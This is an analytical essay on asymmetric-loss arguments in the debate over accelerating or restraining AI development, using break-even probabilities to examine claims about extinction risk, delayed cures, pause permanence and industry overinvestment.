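# Asymmetric-loss arguments for speeding up AI and for holding it back

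## What an asymmetric-loss argument is and which probability it leaves out

An asymmetric-loss argument says that one mistake would do far more harm than the opposite mistake, so people should guard against the more harmful one. For example, makers build smoke alarms that go off too easily because a false alarm over burnt toast is a nuisance, but a missed fire can kill. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), some people use this form of argument to defend restraint, which means slowing, pausing, limiting or stopping the development or deployment of more capable AI. Others use it to defend acceleration, which means building or deploying more capable AI sooner than would otherwise happen, or opposing measures that would slow it.

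Both sides made asymmetric-loss arguments in November 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, wrote that the stakes of overregulating AI are "minuscule" compared with the stakes of underregulating it. Twenty days later the user wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wrote that never developing superintelligence would be worse than "even a moderate existential risk". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

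Grace's sentence compares the sizes of two losses but gives no likelihood for either. wolajacy's sentence gives a likelihood for one outcome, with the word "moderate", but none for the other. A reader could agree with both authors about how bad each outcome would be and still not know whether to speed up or slow down. Some arithmetic from decision theory, the study of how to choose well, shows what is missing.

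### Acts, states and losses

An act is something the decision-maker can choose. A state is a way the world may be that the decision-maker does not control. "Building now leads to catastrophe" is a state, even though it mentions building, because it is about what building would do. Similarly, whether the ice on a pond would bear a skater is settled before anyone steps onto it.

The simplest version of the AI choice has two acts, going ahead and holding back, and two states, dangerous and safe. Each entry below is a loss, which is how much worse an act turns out than the other act would have in the same state.

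| | Dangerous: building now leads to catastrophe | Safe: building now does not lead to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | a | 0 |
| Hold back | 0 | b |

Loss a is how much worse going ahead turns out than holding back, if going ahead is dangerous. Loss b is how much worse holding back turns out than going ahead, if going ahead is safe. Both are positive numbers, in whatever unit the decision-maker uses for how bad an outcome is.

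A zero means only that the other act would have been worse in that state. A world that holds back in the dangerous state may still have wars, epidemics and other troubles. Anything that both acts have in common in a given state adds the same amount to both rows, so it doesn't affect the choice.

The quantity a therefore covers only the part of the catastrophe that holding back would avert. Suppose extinction is 100 times as bad as a wasted pause, and the pause would prevent extinction in only one dangerous case out of ten, because in the other nine somebody builds the same thing afterwards and it goes just as badly. Then a is on average 10 times b, not 100 times. Anyone who argues for restraint by counting the whole of human extinction in a is assuming, usually without saying so, that the restraint would work.

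### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the world is in the dangerous state. The probability of the safe state is then 1 − p. The expected loss of an act is the sum of its losses, each multiplied by the probability of the state in which it occurs:

- expected loss of going ahead = p × a
- expected loss of holding back = (1 − p) × b

Holding back has the smaller expected loss when p × a is greater than (1 − p) × b. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pa > b − pb. Adding pb to both sides gives p(a + b) > b, and dividing by a + b gives the rule:

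**Holding back is better when p > b/(a + b).**

The break-even probability, b/(a + b), is the probability of danger at which the two acts have equal expected loss. If danger is less likely than that, going ahead is better. The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so the argument requires only an estimate of how many times worse one mistake is than the other, without putting a figure on extinction in dollars or lives.

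| a/b | Break-even probability of danger | How probable safety must be before going ahead is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | more than 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.99% | more than 99.01% |
| 10 | 9.1% | more than 90.9% |
| 1 | 50% | more than 50% |
| 1/10 | 90.9% | more than 9.1% |
| 1/100 | 99.01% | more than 0.99% |
| 1/1,000 | 99.9% | more than 0.1% |

The top half shows the world as advocates of restraint tend to describe it, and the bottom half shows it as the keenest advocates of acceleration describe it. If wrongly going ahead is 100 times as bad as wrongly holding back, a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify holding back. If the ratio is reversed, a 1% chance of safety is enough to justify going ahead.

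The asymmetry lowers the probability that one side has to establish. Once the ratio of the two losses is large, making it ten times larger cuts the break-even probability to about a tenth. But the break-even probability stays above zero for any finite ratio, so a small enough chance of danger doesn't justify holding back.

It can also happen that the asymmetry does no work at all. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Someone who held that figure for the dangerous state in the table would favour holding back whenever a is larger than b by any margin. There would be no need to say that extinction is a thousand times worse than delay. (Irving's figure covers the development of such systems in general. The p in the table concerns building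 now, and the step from one to the other needs an argument about what waiting would improve.)

### Why the size of the losses does not settle the choice

Written out with nothing added, the argument for restraint runs:

1. Loss a is much larger than loss b.
2. Therefore, hold back.

This argument is invalid because its premise can be true while its conclusion is false. Suppose a is 100, b is 1 and the probability of danger is 0.5%. The expected loss of going ahead is 0.5, while the expected loss of holding back is 99.5% of 1, or 0.995, which is about twice as much. The argument for acceleration is invalid for the same reason. If b is 100, a is 1 and the probability of danger is 99.5%, holding back has the smaller expected loss even though wrongly holding back is a hundred times worse than wrongly going ahead.

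One more premise about probability repairs it:

1. Loss a is 100 times loss b.
2. The probability of danger is above 1%.
3. The right act is the one with the smaller expected loss.
4. Therefore, hold back.

This version is valid, and its second premise requires only a lower limit on the probability of the danger, not an estimate. On this table, someone who puts the danger at 5% should choose the same policy as someone who puts it at 60%, even though they disagree wildly about AI. Estimates of 0.2% and 2% sound much closer together but call for opposite policies. Much of the public argument about exact figures is therefore irrelevant to this choice, while the question of whether the chance is one in fifty or one in five hundred gets less attention than it deserves.

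Someone might dispute the third premise by rejecting expected loss and choosing whichever act has the smaller maximum loss. Under that rule, "a is larger than b, so hold back" is valid without a probability. But the rule would still favor holding back if a were only slightly larger than b and the chance of danger were one in a billion, and few people would want to run a country or a company that way. Anyone who defends a probability-free argument on these grounds should at least say that they are using this rule.

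Neither rule needs a probability when one act dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. In the table this happens when b is zero or negative, because holding back then loses nothing even if going ahead was safe. For example, a company that can store its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) more securely without spending extra money or time need not estimate the chance of theft first. Likewise, if holding back would avert nothing, then a is zero and going ahead dominates wherever it brings any benefit. But most of the measures people argue about bring a loss in one state and a benefit in the other. Grace's word "minuscule" puts b close to zero, which still leaves a break-even probability, however small.

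Dominance reasoning works only if the states are independent of the act. This argument breaks that condition: "Either AI will kill us or it won't. If it will, we may as well have the new medicines in the meantime. If it won't, the sooner we have them the better. So build it now." Building now looks better in both cases, but whether AI kills anyone depends partly on whether people build it, so the two cases don't qualify as states. The table avoids this mistake by defining the states by what building now would lead to.

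There are also usually more than two options. A government can restrict the most capable systems and leave narrower ones alone, and a company can release a model to a few hundred users before it releases it to everyone. Each option adds a row to the table with its own expected loss. Even if holding back has a lower expected loss than going ahead, a third option may have a lower expected loss than either.

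### How a probability gets hidden

Few people state the invalid argument that baldly. More often, their wording makes it seem that they have already accounted for the probability, and it can do this in at least five ways.

The most common form of the argument is probably "if we are wrong". If we are wrong that AI is safe, everyone dies, and if we are wrong that it is dangerous, we lose a few years. Each half of that sentence assumes a state and gives the loss in it, so the sentence is a fair summary of a and b but contains no information about p. A stronger form drops one of the states altogether. Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, describes the true choice as one between "rushing recklessly ahead and killing everyone" and taking the time to do the job properly. This sets p to 1, so losses in the safe state don't count and any positive a is enough to favor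 holding AI back. Yudkowsky does argue at length for a probability close to 1 in the book that this page accompanies, but a reader who thinks the danger is 3% can't use the sentence without accepting that premise. Grace has a similar image, of a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again, which works well for people who already agree that the danger is real.

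"Possible" can also stand in for "likely". The newsletter writer Oliver Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, shares the worry about superintelligence and complains that the discussion jumps from what such a system could become to the prospect that it exterminates humanity, as if every step between were self-evident. A superintelligence in conflict with people might negotiate, deter them, make itself indispensable or leave for somewhere with more energy, Kornetzke suggests. The complaint has a simple arithmetical side. Take a story with five steps, and give each step an even chance once the earlier ones have happened. Every step is perfectly possible, and the whole story has a probability of about 3%. That is well above the break-even point if a is 100 times b and well below it if a is 10 times b. Calling the story possible does not separate the two cases. (Nor does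 the arithmetic prove that the true figure is low, since there may be many other stories that end in the same place.)

The opposite substitution puts "speculative" in place of "unlikely". *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), by a chartered engineer who writes as prof serious, warns against regulating for "speculative harms" and prefers building the capacity to detect harm and react fast. But "speculative" describes how much evidence there is, so it fits a harm that nobody has yet observed whether its probability is 0.01% or 30%. Part of the essay's case concerns the losses rather than the probability. Early rules can entrench wrong assumptions, protect incumbents and obstruct the experiments that would reveal the risk, all of which raise b. Reacting fast is also a sensible plan for harms that start small and that people can repair, and the size of a depends on whether AI's worst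 harms are of that kind.

A different confusion arises when a loss figure is already an expectation. wolajacy's claim compares an outcome at full weight, never building superintelligence, with a risk, which is an outcome already multiplied by its probability. To use invented numbers, if extinction is a loss of 100, never building is a loss of 30, and building now carries a 10% risk of extinction, then the expected loss from building now is 10, and 30 is indeed worse. But the actual choice is whether to pause, and a pause leads to "never" only with some probability. If one pause in five became permanent, the expected loss from pausing would be 6, which is less than 10 so long as the pause removed the danger. wolajacy does argue that a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long slump in investment that would make a restart difficult. Grace thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely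 long time is low. So the two seem to disagree about the size of b, but much of their disagreement is about a probability included in b.

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and discount a loss twice. For example, they might calculate that a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, enter 80 million in the table as loss a, and then multiply by 1% again. The result, 800,000, is too small by a factor of 100.

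Comparisons also go wrong when the two losses count different people or different periods. Philosophers distinguish a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses, from an impersonal view, which also counts the lives of people who will exist only if the choice goes one way. Either view can be used to fill in the table, but an argument has to use the same one for a and b. Suppose that a is 10 times b when both count only the living, which gives a break-even probability of 9.1%. Now add to a the future generations that extinction would prevent, at a hundred times the number of the living, and leave b alone. The ratio rises to about 1,000 and the break-even probability drops to 0.1%, without any new fact about AI. Someone who counts future generations in a has to count them in b as well, where they may lose little from a short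 delay and a great deal from a permanent halt. An advocate of acceleration makes the matching error by counting every patient who dies during a pause while omitting from a everyone whose birth a catastrophe would prevent.

People who count losses consistently can still reach different answers, because they care about different losses. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* treats the release of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, as a gamble that becomes safer with time. It notes that most actors probably care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants, than about humanity's. A person is more likely to die in a given year than humanity is, so actors who count only themselves will accept a larger risk of catastrophe than would be best for everyone.

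That model also avoids the last of the five, treating "not acting" as free of risk. It assumes, for illustration, that the risk from deploying AGI falls by 10% a year and that humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from other causes. If deploying today would carry a 20% risk, waiting a year removes 2 percentage points of that risk and adds 0.1, so waiting is much safer. If deploying today would carry a 0.5% risk, waiting removes only 0.05 points and adds 0.1, so deploying is the cautious choice. The two options are equally risky when the risk from deployment is about 1%. For a person who faces a 1% chance of dying each year and considers only their own survival, that break-even point is about 9%.

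Which of the two acts counts as inaction depends on who is deciding. If a company deciding whether to train a larger model does nothing, it holds back, but if a legislature deciding whether to pass a law does nothing, the companies go ahead. An argument that assigns inaction a loss of zero will therefore favour restraint for the company and acceleration for the legislature, even though the facts are the same.

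### How people respond to a missing probability

Readers can fail to notice that an argument lacks a premise, and psychologists have some evidence about why. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) proposed that probability influences people less when the outcome arouses strong feeling. They compared people's preferences between a prize that aroused feeling and one that did not. People preferred the unemotional prize when both were certain, but the emotional one when the chance of winning was low. Multiplying the two prizes' values by the same small probability cannot produce that reversal, because the larger value stays larger.

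To explain this, they suggested that for emotionally charged outcomes, the curve relating a probability to the weight people give it in their decisions is steep at both ends and flat in the middle. People therefore respond strongly when an impossible outcome becomes possible, but very little when a middling probability shifts to another middling one. This would help to explain why people can treat "possible" as "likely". *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber, Hsee et al., 2001) argued more broadly that theories of choice had relied too much on the idea that people weigh outcomes by their likelihood and too little on what people feel.

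Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) ran a more detailed test in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*. They asked 40 students in Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, such as insomnia, memory loss and fever. Each student then chose between pairs of drugs, for example one with a 15% chance of fever and another with a 10% chance of insomnia. Each also chose between pairs of gambles that replaced the side effects with the sums of money the student had named. If the students had cared only about how bad each outcome was and how likely, they should have made the same choice in both versions. On average they reversed 46% of their choices.

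The researchers then asked which of two rules best fitted each student's choices. Expected value multiplies outcomes by probabilities, while minimax ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is less bad. Minimax fitted best for 5% of the students when the outcomes were money and for 45% when they were side effects. In a further study, 96 students had to click on boxes to reveal each outcome and probability, and the figures were 21% for money and 76% for side effects. These students looked at outcomes and probabilities about equally often with money, but looked at the probabilities less with side effects.

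Pleasant prospects had a similar effect. In a study of 80 students offered holiday treats, such as a sea view or a massage, the rule of pursuing the best possible outcome regardless of its probability fitted 39% of the students, compared with 4% for matching sums of money. If the finding carries over to AI, the promise of a cure for every disease may lead people to ignore probability about as much as the threat of extinction does, in which case neither side of the debate has an advantage.

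The strength of the effect is uncertain. When Pachur and colleagues pooled the choices, a model in which people distort probabilities without ignoring them fitted the emotional choices about as well as the rules that ignore probabilities. The drugs were also imaginary, whereas *A shocking experiment* (Berns, Capra and colleagues, 2007) used real pain. Each of its 37 volunteers chose 60 times between a lower probability of a stronger electric shock to the foot and a higher probability of a weaker one. On a measure where 1 means no distortion of probability and lower numbers mean more, the median was 0.685, which is equivalent to treating a one-in-six chance as about 23%. Earlier experiments with imaginary losses of money had given 0.69 and 0.70, so people distorted probabilities about as much for shocks as for money.

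If dread alone made people insensitive to probability, the figure for shocks should have been clearly lower than the figure for money. The design of the shock experiment may explain part of the conflict. The volunteers had sat through 120 rounds of possible shocks before they made any choices, so they knew exactly what they were choosing between, and none of their gambles had a chance below one in six. A catastrophe from AI would be a single event that nobody has experienced, and many arguments about it involve probabilities far below one in six. This is closer to the imaginary drugs than to the shocks, though none of these experiments involved AI or anything on the scale of extinction.

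## Arguments that going too slowly is the costlier mistake

People who favour acceleration give several reasons for thinking that b, the loss from wrongly holding back, is large. Some count the patients who will die waiting for cures, and others fear that a pause would never end. Executives at the largest technology companies make a commercial version of the argument, saying that a firm that builds too few data centres will lose its place in the most important technology of the coming decades.

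### Delay costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented if it had not been blocked are "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). A more careful discussion of the idea appeared in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that responded to calls for a moratorium. Its author put the deaths at 150,000 a day and thought advanced enough technology could prevent nearly all of them. The author suggested that anyone who expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should see a good chance of one within years of AI that can do human researchers' work. The author still wanted people to develop powerful AI much more slowly.

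In premises, the argument runs:

1. About 170,000 people die each day.
2. Advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths.
3. Each day of delay in AI delays the cures by a day.
4. Therefore, each day of delay costs many lives.
5. Therefore, do not delay AI.

Step 4 follows from the premises above it. Step 5 doesn't, because nothing in the list covers what might be lost by going ahead. Below are the losses, in lives, for a delay of one year. They assume, in acceleration's favour, that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived and that only people alive today count.

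| | Dangerous: building now kills everyone, and a year's delay would prevent it | Safe: building now kills nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | a = 8.1 billion | 0 |
| Hold back for a year | 0 | b = 62 million |

(The value of a is slightly below the world population of about 8.2 billion because 62 million people would die during the year of waiting.) The break-even probability is 0.76%, the share of living people who would die during the wait. For a ten-year delay it is 7.6%. Andreessen's argument therefore needs the premise that the probability of the danger is below the break-even value, which his sentence does not state.

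Some advocates of acceleration openly count only people alive today. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, bases the case for acceleration largely on faster medical progress and greater prosperity for the billions of people now living. Barnett adds that hardly anyone asks about the next billion years outside discussions of AI. On an impersonal view, which also counts possible future people, the break-even probability would usually be far lower.

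The argument came back in autumn 2026, when several people proposed slowing AI down. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalled a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei therefore strongly accepts the first two premises, but wants to slow down because of the risks.

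Others wanted a much longer delay. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) had described a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) said in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since b grows with every year, readers who agree with Amodei could reject the longer plans without contradicting themselves.

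In November, a doctors' trade magazine published a reply to calls for a slowdown, *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives* (Newton, 2026). Newton, who runs a company that assembles medical records, contrasted possible future harms with harms that people can count today. One example was a warning system for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, that monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. Deaths from sepsis were 18.7% lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported reading of breast scans found 29% more cancers than standard practice, with no more false alarms.

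The Swedish result is strong evidence because the researchers assigned the women at random. The sepsis result is weaker because patients whose alerts clinicians confirm quickly may differ in other ways from those who wait. But both systems already exist, and neither depends on the next generation of frontier models, the most capable ones, so a hospital could keep using them throughout the slowdown that Amodei proposed. Newton partly concedes this by asking anyone who wants to slow only frontier models to say so and to write an exemption for medicine. A commentator in Fortune (2023) made much the same point about Andreessen's manifesto, asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine.

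Newton's evidence even counts against premise 3, because the lives that narrow AI can save by itself don't depend on how soon somebody builds superintelligence.

Clinical trials also weaken premise 3, though less than one might expect. Vasant Narasimhan, who is chief executive of the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, said in an interview published by CEO Interviews that he expected AI to take seven to ten years to deliver treatments for diseases that have none, because the medicines still have to go through trials. According to the Hebrew news report *Pharma Giant's CEO Cools the Excitement* (Kahan, 2026), he said in November 2026 that AI would not cure cancer within a decade and that scientists understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body.

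Suppose that cures always arrive eight years after the AI that discovers them. A year's delay in AI would still delay the cures by a year. The people who die as a result would be those who fall ill eight years from now rather than the 170,000 who will die today, but there may be just as many of them.

Delaying AI may delay cures less when the bottleneck is testing or distribution. If hospitals and regulators can test only so many drugs at once and a queue of promising ones has already formed, then getting more candidates a year later may delay nothing. Distribution matters too. People still die of malaria and tuberculosis, which doctors can already treat, and a better drug would have to reach the same villages. AI might in time loosen these bottlenecks by designing better trials or making treatment cheaper, so a delay could still do harm. But each day of delay to AI would delay cures by at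 most a day, and probably by much less if the delay is short.

Yudkowsky raises the most serious objection. Delaying superintelligence would lead to deaths, Yudkowsky writes, except that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people", while research on treatments can continue without it. An advocate of acceleration can reply that this again treats the catastrophe as nearly certain, and that if its probability is 3%, the patients would live to see their cures in 97 cases out of 100. Newton also argues that a thought experiment should not outrank a randomised trial. But the trial measured how well software reads breast scans, which gives no information about the chance that a much more capable system would escape human control.

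People who agree about the danger can still reach different answers about delay if they disagree about how far premise 3 holds. Suppose someone puts the risk from building now at 5% and thinks a year's delay would remove a tenth of it, or half a percentage point. That reduction is too small to justify the delay if waiting leads to all 62 million deaths, but large enough if bottlenecks and narrower AI halve that number.

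### A pause may never end

People can at least estimate the harm from a delay of known length, but some opponents of a pause think no one could control how long it lasted. wolajacy argued that a pause would bring on an AI winter, because AI progress depends on two forces. One is Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, which works slowly. The other is investment, which works quickly but depends on debt prices and the mood of investors, who are easily frightened. In wolajacy's view, AI progress looks exponential only because spending has grown so fast.

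The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a related worry in a November 2026 interview with a16z, Andreessen's venture capital firm, that restraint could become entrenched. Together the two make this argument:

1. A pause would break the momentum of investment, or create rules and habits that are hard to undo.
2. So a pause might never end.
3. Never building superintelligence would be about as bad as extinction.
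4. Therefore, do not pause.

"Might" in the second step hides a probability. Call it q, the chance that a pause becomes permanent. Give both extinction and a permanent pause a loss of 100, ignore the cost of a temporary delay, and suppose that the pause would prevent the catastrophe. The losses are then:

| | Dangerous: building now leads to extinction | Safe: building now does not lead to extinction |
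|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | a = 100 × (1 − q) | 0 |
| Pause | 0 | b = 100 × q |

Loss a is below 100 because a permanent pause would, on these assumptions, lose as much as it saved. The break-even probability equals q, so pausing is better if the danger is more likely than a permanent halt. Someone who sees a 10% chance of danger and a 2% chance of a permanent halt should pause, even after granting that never building superintelligence would be as bad as extinction.

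Few people need to grant that a permanent pause would be as bad as extinction. wolajacy reverses the title of Yudkowsky's book and writes that if no one builds it, everyone dies. This is true in the sense that everyone alive today will eventually die without a great advance in medicine, but they would live for decades first, and their grandchildren would exist. If a permanent pause is only half as bad as extinction, the break-even probability falls to half of q.

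wolajacy's case about momentum doesn't reach "never" by itself, either. Even if a pause left only Moore's law to drive progress, a training run that only the richest companies can afford today would get cheaper as chips improved, until universities or small firms could pay for it. That would take much longer, and the wait might cost a great many lives by the reckoning of the last argument. It would still end.

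A pause could more plausibly become permanent through entrenchment, which some advocates of restraint hope for. In *Against SURA* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander describes plans for a global pause lasting decades, during which people might "fortify" it so that it could last indefinitely. An international halt could also become permanent without anyone intending it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", or halting further progress, from "green-lighting", or approving the next step once it is safe enough. Green-lighting is harder to set up because countries that judge together whether a system is safe may have to share secrets about how it works. Governments in a hurry might therefore agree on how to stop and postpone deciding how to restart.

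Grace answers that people will remember a technology this valuable. "Forever is a long time," Grace writes, and compares the worry to thinking that present society is so much more capable of acting than future societies that it should make a huge sacrifice to keep the decision for itself. This is a good argument against anyone who says "never", because each later generation would have its own sick people, ambitious companies and reasons to restart, and a permanent pause would have to outlast all of these.

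Carlsmith's essay supplies a second reason to doubt permanence. Research on algorithms is harder to monitor than large stocks of chips, so as algorithms improve, whatever computing power escapes the restrictions can do more and more. Carlsmith worries that this would make a pause too short and unstable, which is the opposite of Bostrom's fear. (Both could be right about different treaties.)

A pause can also come with a condition for ending it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a single company stop research on more capable models but resume training if its example doesn't lead others to pause. Staff would move to making AI safe or to improving products, so the company would keep its people and some of its income. This addresses lost momentum, at least within one firm. It helps less with a law or treaty that binds everyone, and it depends on the company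 recognising when the condition has been met. Irving points out in the same post that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing.

### What happened to nuclear power

Nuclear power is the usual example of a valuable technology that societies gave up out of fear. According to quotations collected by AI for Less Suffering, Andreessen wrote in his manifesto that people invented the precautionary principle to prevent the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power. The principle is roughly the idea that one should guard against a serious harm before anyone has proved it.

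The history of nuclear power offers some support to both sides. American regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, but nobody forgot how valuable electricity was. When American companies did build again, they finished years late and far over budget, partly because so few of them had recent experience, the kind of restart problem wolajacy predicts. Meanwhile, coal plants that reactors might have replaced kept killing people through air pollution, a real harm of restraint that was hard to see because it didn't happen in a single dramatic event.

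But the halt in reactor construction was neither worldwide nor permanent. France kept building reactors through the 1980s, and China has built dozens since 2000. Japan took its whole fleet offline after the 2011 Fukushima accident and has since restarted part of it. Fear was also not the only cause of the halt. American utilities were already cancelling reactor orders before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, as electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected and building costs rose.

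Grace's reply needs amending, because a society can remember a technology and still leave it mostly unused for thirty years. If a pause in AI lasted that long, and nothing else reduced the death rate, nearly two billion people would die during it, and the break-even probability would be about 23% on the first argument's assumptions. Opponents of a pause would have a stronger case if they argued from a long accidental delay, which is a more plausible threat than a permanent one.

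Two differences between AI and nuclear power make a permanent halt less likely for AI. A country that gives up nuclear power can still get electricity from coal or gas, while nothing else would do what advocates expect of superintelligence, so the pressure to return to AI should be stronger. Reactors have also remained enormous projects that take years and can't be hidden, whereas reaching a given level of AI ability gets cheaper over time. But nuclear power survived partly because some countries carried on when others stopped, which a global agreement on AI would aim to prevent. Carlsmith notes that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control. If they controlled it well for long enough, the history of nuclear power would be a poor guide to AI, and Bostrom's worry would deserve more weight.

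### Underinvesting is worse than overinvesting

In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said that the risk of underinvesting in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. The same week Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, saw a meaningful chance that many companies were building too much, but thought it worse to be "out of position" on the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years, NBC DFW reported. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that the risk was higher on the other side, because a company might plan for superintelligence in five years and find that it was possible in three (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*).

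The argument has the familiar form, although a and b are now sums of money and the bad state is a commercial disappointment:

1. If a firm builds too much, it wastes some of the money.
2. If it builds too little, it falls behind in the most important technology of the period.
3. Falling behind would cost it far more than the waste.
4. Therefore, build more.

| | AI revenue disappoints | AI revenue arrives |
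|---|---|---|
| Build heavily | a = money wasted | 0 |
| Build less | 0 | b = profits lost by falling behind |

The unstated probability is the chance that revenue disappoints. Zuckerberg's "meaningful chance" is closer to a probability than what most arguments of this type offer. Pichai said Google can use the infrastructure for other things, which is a reason why a, the loss from overbuilding, might be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is $200 billion and b, the loss from underbuilding, is $1,000 billion. The firm should then build unless it thinks disappointment is more than 83% likely, so an executive who thought it 75% likely would still be right to spend the money.

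This reasoning causes trouble when every firm follows it. Much of the business a firm loses by falling behind goes to its rivals. Suppose that rivals would take $900 billion of the $1,000 billion and that nobody would get the remaining $100 billion.

| Whose losses | a | b | Build less if the chance of disappointment is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | $200 billion | $1,000 billion | 83% |
| All firms together | $200 billion | $100 billion | 33% |

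If everyone agrees that the chance of disappointment is 50%, each firm should build heavily, although the firms would do better as a group if they all built less. Pichai ended his sentence with the words "for us here", so he made no claim about the industry. David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, took the two executives' remarks as support for the view that game theory and the fear of missing out drive the spending more than revenue does. In 2024 he calculated that the technology industry would need $600 billion a year in AI revenue to justify what it had spent on chips and data centres.

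A possible reply draws on a finding by the economist William Nordhaus, cited in Andreessen's manifesto, that creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it creates, while most of the rest goes to other people. If so, society could lose far more than firms do when the industry builds too little. Society may also lose less than firms do when they build too much, because customers get cheap computing from the excess, much as internet users benefited from the fibre-optic cables that bankrupt telecoms companies had laid before 2001.

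This is a fair reason not to treat the industry's loss as society's loss, but Nordhaus's finding concerns the whole value of a technology. If Meta builds less and Google supplies the same service on the same day, the public still gets nearly all of that value. The public has to wait only when the industry as a whole slows down. The earlier argument about delay and deaths was about whether such a wait would be harmful, and the executives' fear of falling behind doesn't help answer that question. Their calculations also leave out any harm the technology might do to people other than shareholders. That is natural in an earnings call, but it is a serious gap in an argument about public policy.

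Spending had grown much larger by 2026. Alphabet planned capital expenditure of $175 billion to $185 billion for that year, close to the "couple of hundred billion" that Zuckerberg was prepared to see wasted, and Meta had announced at least $600 billion of American investment through 2028. In February 2026, Pichai said the investment made sense and pointed to surging demand for Google's cloud services, Fortune reported. That demand is evidence of real returns for Google, but weaker evidence of returns for the industry, because an order for computing power counts as revenue for Google even when the customer is another AI company that has yet to earn the money back. Judging whether firms together have overbuilt would require knowing how much the final users of AI are willing to pay.

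If fear of rivals drives much of the investment, the executives' argument is a serious reason against a firm pausing alone, because it risks losing its customers to the others. A joint pause would remove most of that risk if everyone kept to it. Once one firm was allowed to start again, its rivals would have the same reason to follow that they had in 2024, which makes wolajacy's lasting slump in investment somewhat less plausible.

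## Arguments that going too fast is the costlier mistake

Advocates of restraint think the loss from wrongly going ahead (a) is much larger than the loss from wrongly holding back. Their estimates of the danger range from near certainty to a fraction of 1%, and the lower the estimate, the less restraint they can reasonably ask for.

### Extinction is permanent and delay is not

Three researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, made an early statement of this argument. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, warned of catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, and added that if people wait for more advanced systems before they act, it may be too late. Add the usual claim about delay, and the argument runs:

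1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover.
2. Humanity can recover from a delay, because the benefits of AI would still come later.
3. By the time the danger is obvious, it may be too late to prevent it.
4. Therefore, hold back now.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supports the third premise in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He points out that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up, and that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive.

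Permanence affects the size of *a*. Suppose that an ordinary year is worth 1 and a year with advanced AI is worth 2, that humanity has 1,000 years ahead of it if the catastrophe doesn't happen, and that a ten-year delay would prevent the catastrophe.

| | Dangerous: building now leads to extinction | Safe: building now does not lead to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | a = 1,990 | 0 |
| Hold back for ten years | 0 | b = 10 |

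If humanity has 1,000 years ahead of it and a better year is worth two ordinary ones, holding back gives ten ordinary years and 990 better ones, worth 1,990 in total. Going ahead gives 2,000 if it is safe and nothing if it isn't, so holding back is the better choice when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.5%. That threshold would be 5% if humanity had only 100 years ahead of it, and 0.05% if it had 10,000. Nick Bostrom's calculation of "astronomical waste" extends the same reasoning to all the lives that the reachable universe could support. But a longer future doesn't make the catastrophe any more likely, and the words "could" and "may" in the premises don't specify how likely it is.

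A good objection to the second premise is that humanity may recover from a ten-year delay, but the people who die during it will not. Yudkowsky's reply about patients, that extinction would kill them too, also applies here. Even counting only people now alive, the break-even probability for a ten-year delay was 7.6%, so someone who puts the danger at 20% can accept the objection and still favour the delay.

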